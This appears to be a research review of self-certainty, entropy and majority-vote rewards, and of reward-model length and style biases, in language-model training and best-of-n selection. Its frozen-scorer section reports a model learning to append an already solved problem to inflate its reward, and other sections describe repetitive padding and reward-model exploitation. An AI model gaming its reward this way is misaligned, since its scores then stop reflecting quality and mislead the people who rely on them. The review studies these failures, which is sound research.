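The random reward achieved about half the gain of self-certainty and a third of the gain of negative entropy. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the reward, but much of negative entropy's lead comes from AIME, where the score is based on only 30 problems. However, when Zhao and colleagues used a random reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model without instruction tuning, its performance dropped severely.

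Training a model to have higher entropy, and so less certainty, can also improve it. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when trained with entropy regularization, which encourages higher entropy, and no reward for correct answers. If raising and lowering entropy both improve a model, the improvement from lowering it is poor evidence that certainty identifies good reasoning.

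The control result hardest to reconcile with the certainty account comes from rewarding wrong answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, and rewarded agreement with that answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. In separate runs, they also trained a model on each of six problems where the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. Every run corrected the model's answers to the same two other problems, but those two had already proved easy to correct in an earlier experiment, so this result shows only that such transfer is possible.

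### When accuracy starts to fall

The gains often don't last. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same MATH problems as Zhao and colleagues, with eight answers per problem, and tested the models every 20 steps. These are the MATH500 accuracies with self-certainty as the reward.

| Steps | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
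| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The instruction-tuned model already followed the format, so it had little room to improve and declined from the start. The math model, which had been trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving. Qwen2.5-3B began to decline after about 20 steps.

That is hard to reconcile with the 61.2% that Zhao and colleagues report for the same model after 58 steps. Different settings may explain it. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but remained stable at 1 × 10⁻⁶. They describe self-certainty as a weaker training signal that is more sensitive to such choices.

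Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran Intuitor for longer on three models, and all three improved early and then got worse. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero. The same Llama model had improved steadily in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

He and colleagues tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five label-free rewards, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Their most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through 17,000 problems. It used agreement with the majority answer as the reward, which isn't a confidence score but needs no labels either. With the same reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output held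 up throughout. (Step counts from different studies aren't comparable, because a step can cover a few hundred answers or more than a thousand.)

Over 600 training steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that a model can become certain about a few dozen problems without changing how it answers others.

### Why it ends in collapse

The majority-vote reward has the simplest mathematics. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a question agree with the majority. If agreement earns a reward of 1, the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty raises that share to

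p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 0.5, the majority answer's share rises from 60% to 92% after one round and 99% after two. He et al. prove that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct, so a correct minority answer that started at 40% would fall to 1% after two rounds.

Their proof measures the penalty from the latest version of the model. If it were measured from the original model, the share in this example would stop at 92%. But β is far smaller in practice (0.005 in Zhang and colleagues' runs), and at that value the share could become indistinguishable from 100% even with the penalty measured from the original.

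He et al. argue that confidence rewards work in the same way, by sharpening preferences the model already has. They trained a model on 25 individual problems, rewarding mean log-probability, and compared its most probable answer to each problem before and after training. Two answers changed from wrong to correct and one from correct to wrong. On the other 22 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer.

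### What happens to the text

Each reward damages the text differently, in ways mostly consistent with the earlier arithmetic. Rewarding the summed log-probability quickly shortened Qwen2.5-3B's answers and sharply reduced its accuracy. Rewarding the mean log-probability lengthened Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers until training became unstable. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, He and colleagues saw the same split, with multiplying the token probabilities leading to very short answers and averaging their logarithms leading to repetitive padding.

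Negative entropy also led to repetition in Zhao and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-1.5B. After only a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. It already produced a fair number of repetitive answers, so the reward could reinforce repetition from the beginning, and repetition strengthens itself once it starts. The stronger Qwen2.5-3B peaked at about the same accuracy as with self-certainty, but its accuracy then declined steadily while its answers got longer.

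Self-certainty held up better in both studies. It declined slowly in He and colleagues' comparison and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. This counts somewhat against the earlier calculation that self-certainty favors loops, perhaps because real tails aren't even. The samples may also have contained too few loops for the reward to reinforce.

Zhang and colleagues' results are less favorable to self-certainty. On Qwen2.5-3B, training collapsed with both of the rewards other than self-certainty. But on Qwen3-4B, self-certainty lowered MATH500 accuracy from 59.1% to 52.2% in 80 steps, while negative entropy raised it to 78.8%. Much of that rise may be due to the 3,072-token limit on MATH500 answers. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, at least, sometimes found the right answer and then kept checking it until it reached the limit. On AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, negative entropy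 lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.0% to 30.8% in the same 80 steps.

A subtler loss is that models reconsider less. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often models used 14 low-confidence words, such as "but", "wait" and "maybe". With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B and by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B over 80 training steps. A reward for certainty discourages these words even when the doubt they express is justified.

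Training on negative entropy first helped and then hurt Qwen3-1.7B on one polynomial problem. Before this training, the model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept generating text about how to write it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps, it gave the correct answer in a short solution. After 80 steps, its solution was equally tidy, but it added the x terms incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

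Variety is harder to assess. Zhao and colleagues found that the seven answers to a problem became more alike in whether they were correct, but no more so than when the model was trained with an answer key. This measure can't show whether all seven answers use the same method and wording.

To find which tokens cause the harm, Lu and colleagues sorted each answer's tokens by self-certainty and used the average of one band as the reward. Rewarding the certainty of the most certain tenth gave fast early gains followed by a large decline. Rewarding that of the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain, and accuracy on held-out problems ended at about 60%. This fits the earlier point that self-certainty depends heavily on tokens that were already almost certain.

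Their own method rewards an answer only if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers in enough of these bands, and it leaves out very short answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its final version averaged 39.2% over 12 tests, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor's best version. On Qwen3-1.7B, it still ended at 45.3%, slightly below its peak of 46.6%.

### When a frozen copy gives the reward

In Intuitor the model being trained also computes the reward, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using a frozen copy of the original model to score all the answers. Near the 100th update, the model trained against the frozen copy learned to add another, already solved problem after its answer. The answers suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training with the current model as scorer stayed stable over the same period.

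This is the padding problem from the earlier calculation. Here the predictable filler is a solved problem, and the model learned to add it without being instructed to.

It is less clear why the current scorer was not exploited in the same way. Perhaps a model that is becoming more certain of everything it writes gains less from adding easy text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes solved the given problem and then moved on to an unrelated one, and it did this more and more when trained with the current model as scorer. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers to stop it. Their prompt for the 3-billion-parameter model also includes an instruction to stop right after the final answer, which discourages the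 same behavior.

Zhao and colleagues tried adjusting the model's parameters to raise self-certainty directly, which inflates the score faster than reinforcing the more certain answers. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Direct adjustment can make the token distributions more peaked without improving the text, for instance by lowering the probabilities of tokens the model would never have written.

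### From training back to best-of-n

Best-of-n resembles the frozen-scorer experiment more than ordinary Intuitor training, because the model that scores the candidates never changes. Intuitor's stability with a scorer that changes during training is therefore not evidence that selection is reliable. The frozen copy gave higher scores to answers with a second problem attached. This is a flaw in the score, so best-of-n would also favor such an answer if one appeared among its candidates.

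The exploit took hold after about 22,400 training answers, and each update made the next example more likely. Selection has no such feedback. Choosing one of n samples can multiply the chance of any kind of answer by at most n, while training has no comparable limit. With 64 samples, a kind of answer that the model writes once in a million times reaches the user at most 64 times in a million.

Training also moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does. He and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. These figures are almost certainly averages per token, because a divergence that small over whole answers is too small to allow such large changes in behavior. For a 500-token answer, the larger figure would come to about 57 nats, while the divergence for best-of-64 is at most 3.17 nats.

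So a collapse after hundreds of training updates doesn't predict a collapse when selecting from n = 64 answers. It does show which kinds of text to look for in the pool. Some of them appear without this training, such as Qwen2.5-7B's unrelated second problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B's repetitive answers.

The gains from training carry over to selection no better than the failures do. A model that learns to put its answer in a box improves on every question, but selection benefits from formatting only when the sampled answers include both well-formatted and badly formatted ones. Before selecting, Kang and colleagues removed answers their software couldn't read, so little of this benefit was left in their best-of-n tests.

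## Whether reward models show the same biases

One of the main reasons to select answers by likelihood or certainty is to avoid the faults of reward models, so it matters whether reward models favor the same kinds of text. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If the longer answer is marked better slightly more often, the reward model can learn to reward length itself.

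### How closely reward follows length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from training against a reward model came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on web questions, technical questions and conversations, then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. In this comparison, 2% of the gain remained for web questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

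Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56%, 64% and 59% of the time on the three tasks. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 63% and 58%. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may also favor length.

Selecting the longest of 8 samples had less effect. It raised average length from 100 to 141 tokens on web questions, from 59 to 117 in conversations and from 203 to 249 on technical questions, the largest increases any selector could produce with 8 samples. But the judges clearly preferred the longest answers only on technical questions (57%).

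On web questions, balancing the preference data by length lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. For conversations, the correlation barely changed.

Newer reward models depend much less on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models from Skywork and AllenAI and an older one based on DeBERTa. The table gives the correlation between each model's reward and answer length. The first column covers answers to different prompts from RewardBench2, a reward-model test. The other two give the average correlation within sets of 64 answers to the same prompt, using general instructions from AlpacaEval and math problems from GSM8K.

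| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench2 | Same prompt, AlpacaEval | Same question, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the answers differ between datasets and the first column uses rank correlations. Still, the pooled figures alone would greatly overestimate how much these models lengthen answers in best-of-n, and for AllenAI's model even the direction of the effect changes.

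No one appears to have published a curve of answer length against the number of samples, n, for these models, but the correlations allow an estimate. If reward and length are roughly normally distributed within a pool, the selected answer's length should differ from the average, in standard deviations, by the correlation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum is 1.42 for 8 samples and 2.34 for 64. On AlpacaEval, Skywork-Llama-8B would then select answers 0.19 standard deviations longer than average with 8 samples and 0.31 longer with 64, while AllenAI's model would select answers 0.14 shorter with 64. On GSM8K, the shift would be below 0.1 for all four recent models and about 0.7 for the older one.

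The same formula gives a much larger shift for lowest group confidence. Mallappa's audit found that this score had a correlation of −0.53 with log length within MATH500 problems, which implies that choosing the highest-scoring of 64 samples gives chains 1.2 standard deviations shorter than average. The models and problems differ, but on math this reward-free selector seems to depend on length far more than current reward models do.

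To test the effect of padding, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct GSM8K solutions from about 171 words to 477, then paired both the original and the padded version with a wrong answer of about 184 words. The older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer ones picked it less often, so their developers may have overcorrected for the bias toward long answers. Length hardly affects how these newer models rank ordinary GSM8K samples, so they may mainly penalize answers that are much longer than usual.

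### What happens when developers correct for length

One published correction fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the rewards. In Fein and colleagues' test on AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. However, the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K with 64 samples, the correction lowered the accuracy of the answers selected by AllenAI's reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

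Fein and colleagues' own method removes a "length direction" from the reward model's internal activations before the model computes its score. This direction is the difference between the average activations for verbose answers and for concise ones. Removing it lowered the average within-prompt correlation to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on GSM8K. Average GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the older model. The accuracy of the four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points.

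A length correction can also strengthen another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already give them lower scores.

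That experiment involved training, which changes a model's outputs more than selection does. But Lamparth and colleagues recommend also testing corrections with best-of-n selection, and reporting confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published works they surveyed gave enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without creating another.

### Formatting and tone

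RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, separates formatting from correctness by presenting each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown (headings, lists and bold type). In the "easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" pairs the incorrect one does. For example, a reward model that scored 90% on the easy pairs and 40% on the hard ones would be choosing mostly by style.

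Reward models can also have narrower biases, such as favoring bold text and openings like "Sure!", so *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects human votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that strongly favors long, formatted text should do badly on these pairs.

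A confident tone has a large effect on reward models' scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the direct answer more often than to the hedged one, although the hedged answer would be better for a reader.

Certainty scores probably share this bias, because words such as "maybe" and "wait" tend to have low token confidence. Both kinds of selector may also favor formatting, since formatting tokens scored high in the data from Zhou and colleagues.

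Reward models' scores also vary with which language model's writing an answer resembles. Fein and colleagues computed how likely each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models, then compared the likelihood under each model with the median of the others. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text that was unusually likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The correlations for Llama-2-7B ranged from −0.21 to 0.16. Agreement between a reward model and a likelihood score may therefore depend on which model wrote the answers.

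### Reward models in large pools

When a reward model selects the answers, quality commonly rises at first as the number of samples grows, then falls, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which selection got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

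*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on pools of up to 405 answers, with a separate "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. The standard reward model gave its own selections the highest scores of the three, while the gold model scored those selections lowest. (The gold model may have biases of its own, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.)

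*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a turning point of this kind must occur under its assumptions. It also studies a softer rule that draws an answer at random, with higher probabilities for answers with higher rewards, so that one overrated answer is less likely to be chosen every time.

### The trade-off between reward and likelihood

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found that reward and likelihood can move in opposite directions. Their result concerns aligned models, meaning models that developers have trained toward human preferences. If p(y) is the probability of an answer before this training, q(y) its probability afterward, r(y) its reward and β the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal result of training satisfies

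log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In a large sample from the aligned model, the average of log q(y) is almost certain to be close to the negative of the model's entropy, just as the share of heads in a long run of fair coin flips is almost certain to be close to half. The average of log p(y) plus the average of r(y)/β must therefore be nearly constant. With β = 0.1, a sample whose average log-probability under the old model is 10 nats lower must have an average reward about 1 point higher.

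Tan and colleagues compared reward with likelihood for answers from an aligned version of Llama 2 7B, generating 2,000 answers with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across resampled collections of answers, average reward and average likelihood under the original model had a correlation of −0.93. Across the 50,000 individual answers, the rank correlation was positive, at 0.38, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

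The theorem only partly explains the correlation of −0.93. In a large sample from one fixed model, both averages settle near their expected values, so there is little room for one to rise while the other falls. The wide range in the experiment came from changing the sampling settings, which changes the distribution the answers come from. The strong negative correlation is therefore mainly an empirical finding about one family of models.

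For best-of-n, the result suggests that a selector based on the original model's likelihood could disagree with a reward model. If two answers are equally probable under the aligned model, the formula implies that the one with the higher reward was less probable under the original model, so the likelihood selector would choose the other answer.

However, this doesn't mean that the selectors in the earlier experiments disagree. They mostly use the probabilities of the model that wrote the answers, and for an aligned model those probabilities already include the reward. The −0.93 figure also comes from comparing whole collections of answers, while best-of-n compares single answers to one prompt. The positive figure for single answers is closer to best-of-n, but it pools answers to 1,000 prompts. The theorem also doesn't cover self-certainty or the other certainty scores.

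### Whether there is anything to exploit

Supporters of selection without a reward model can argue that an optimizer can only exploit a learned judge that makes mistakes. No one trained a model's own probabilities to grade answers, so on this view they leave nothing to exploit, and picking the highest-scoring answer from a large pool should do no harm. Kang and colleagues come close to this argument when they list reward hacking among the faults of reward models and say that meaningless extra reasoning can't raise self-certainty.

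Even a score with no learned judge can be exploited if it sometimes departs from quality and a process searches for high scores. Singhal and colleagues' length formula had no learned part, and answers from a model trained on it with a KL penalty won 64% of comparisons in conversations. Without the penalty, answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%. In code selection, a bare return statement could score near the top on summed log-probability because of the formula alone.

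The probabilities of a model trained only to predict text reflect what people tend to write rather than what they approve of. The formula from Tan and colleagues shows that an aligned model's probabilities also reflect a learned judgment, since its log-probability contains a reward divided by β. Even if developers never trained an explicit reward model, one can work backward from the two models' probabilities to what Tan and colleagues call a "secret" reward. If that reward is higher for long or confident answers, the likelihood score will partly share that bias. Certainty scores come from the same trained network, but no equally simple formula relates them to the reward.

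Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a fixed preference for bad text can do harm without anyone exploiting it. Selecting MATH answers or Codex programs by likelihood became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew. Self-certainty did better, but Kang and colleagues warn that samples with "spuriously high confidence scores" can skew it. In training, a frozen scorer favored answers padded with an extra solved problem.

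A likelihood score's faults come largely from its formula, so a developer can predict them and filter out empty, cut-off or repetitive answers. A reward model's faults depend on its training data and are harder to predict on unfamiliar tasks, as the smaller reward model's poor results on CRUXEval-O suggest. However, unlike a likelihood score, a reward model can learn from people that text stuck in a loop is worthless.

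### The selectors compared

| Selector | Length bias | Style favored | Source of the bias | As n grows | Known correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Short | Refusals, early endings, trivial code | Every token lowers the sum | Accuracy can fall | Length normalization, word reward |
| Mean log-probability | Often long | Repetition, padding, copied text | Easy tokens dilute surprising ones | Accuracy levels off or falls on some tasks | Filters for repetitive or unfinished text |
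| Self-certainty | Little in pooled data, unknown within questions | Probably predictable, formatted text | Nearly certain tokens count heavily | Accuracy rose up to 64 samples | Rank-weighted voting where answers can be compared |
| Lowest group confidence | Short on the math tests | Probably text with few hesitations | Longer chains have more windows | Not tested for picking one answer | Removing the length trend, which also removed the signal |
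| Reward models in 2023 | Long | Longer, more detailed text | Preference data | Quality rises, then often falls | Balanced data, at a cost in accuracy |
| Recent reward models | Small, in either direction | Confident tone, some models' styles, sometimes Markdown | Preference data and overcorrection | Quality can still rise and then fall | Removing a length direction, softer selection |

*SCARL* (2026), a training method that measures confidence by summed log-probability, deliberately keeps the sum's bias toward short answers instead of treating it as a fault. The paper argues that all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so differences in length reflect the model's behavior.

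### Both kinds of selector on one pool

Few studies have applied both kinds of selector to the same answers. Kang and colleagues did, with mixed results, but they didn't compare the lengths or styles of the selected answers.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) compares reward models with the confidence of a model trained to judge its own answers. The confidence score comes from the model's reply to "Is the answer correct?" With 16 samples, Llama reached 84.0% on the math test MathQA using this score, compared with 82.1% using a reward model of similar size. The two methods were within 0.7 points of each other in the other five comparisons. Because the model was trained to judge answers, these results provide little evidence about raw token probabilities.

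*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors on questions about causal graphs, where several different answers can be correct. On the same pools of eight answers, a Skywork reward model and the answering model's own binary confidence score were each right about 30% of the time. A program that checked the causal logic reached 42.1%, and a version that checked only structure and format reached 23.5%. Two selectors with equal accuracy could still choose quite different texts, and the study doesn't compare the length or style of the answers they chose.

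Other researchers combine a reward with a term close to likelihood. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies* covers regularized best-of-n, one version of which subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. If a rule always returns one particular answer, its KL divergence from the original model is that answer's negative log-probability, so the selector maximizes the reward plus a weight times the answer's log-probability summed over its tokens.

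Adding a weighted summed log-probability to the reward can bring back the preference for short answers. In the earlier example, the refusal had a summed log-probability of −2.77 and the correct answer −10.26. If a reward model gives the refusal 0 and the correct answer 4, the correct answer scores higher only if the weight on log-probability is below about 0.53. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the reward of answers that look atypical. This may be safer, because a repetitive loop can be highly probable token by token and still look unlike a normal answer.

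No study appears to have compared the length and style of the answers that a reward model and a token-based confidence score each select from the same pool. RM-Bench would allow a quick first test, since its answers already come in three styles and an open-weight model could be used to compute the self-certainty of each. A test on natural samples would also need human ratings, because an automatic grader could share a bias with one of the two selection methods.
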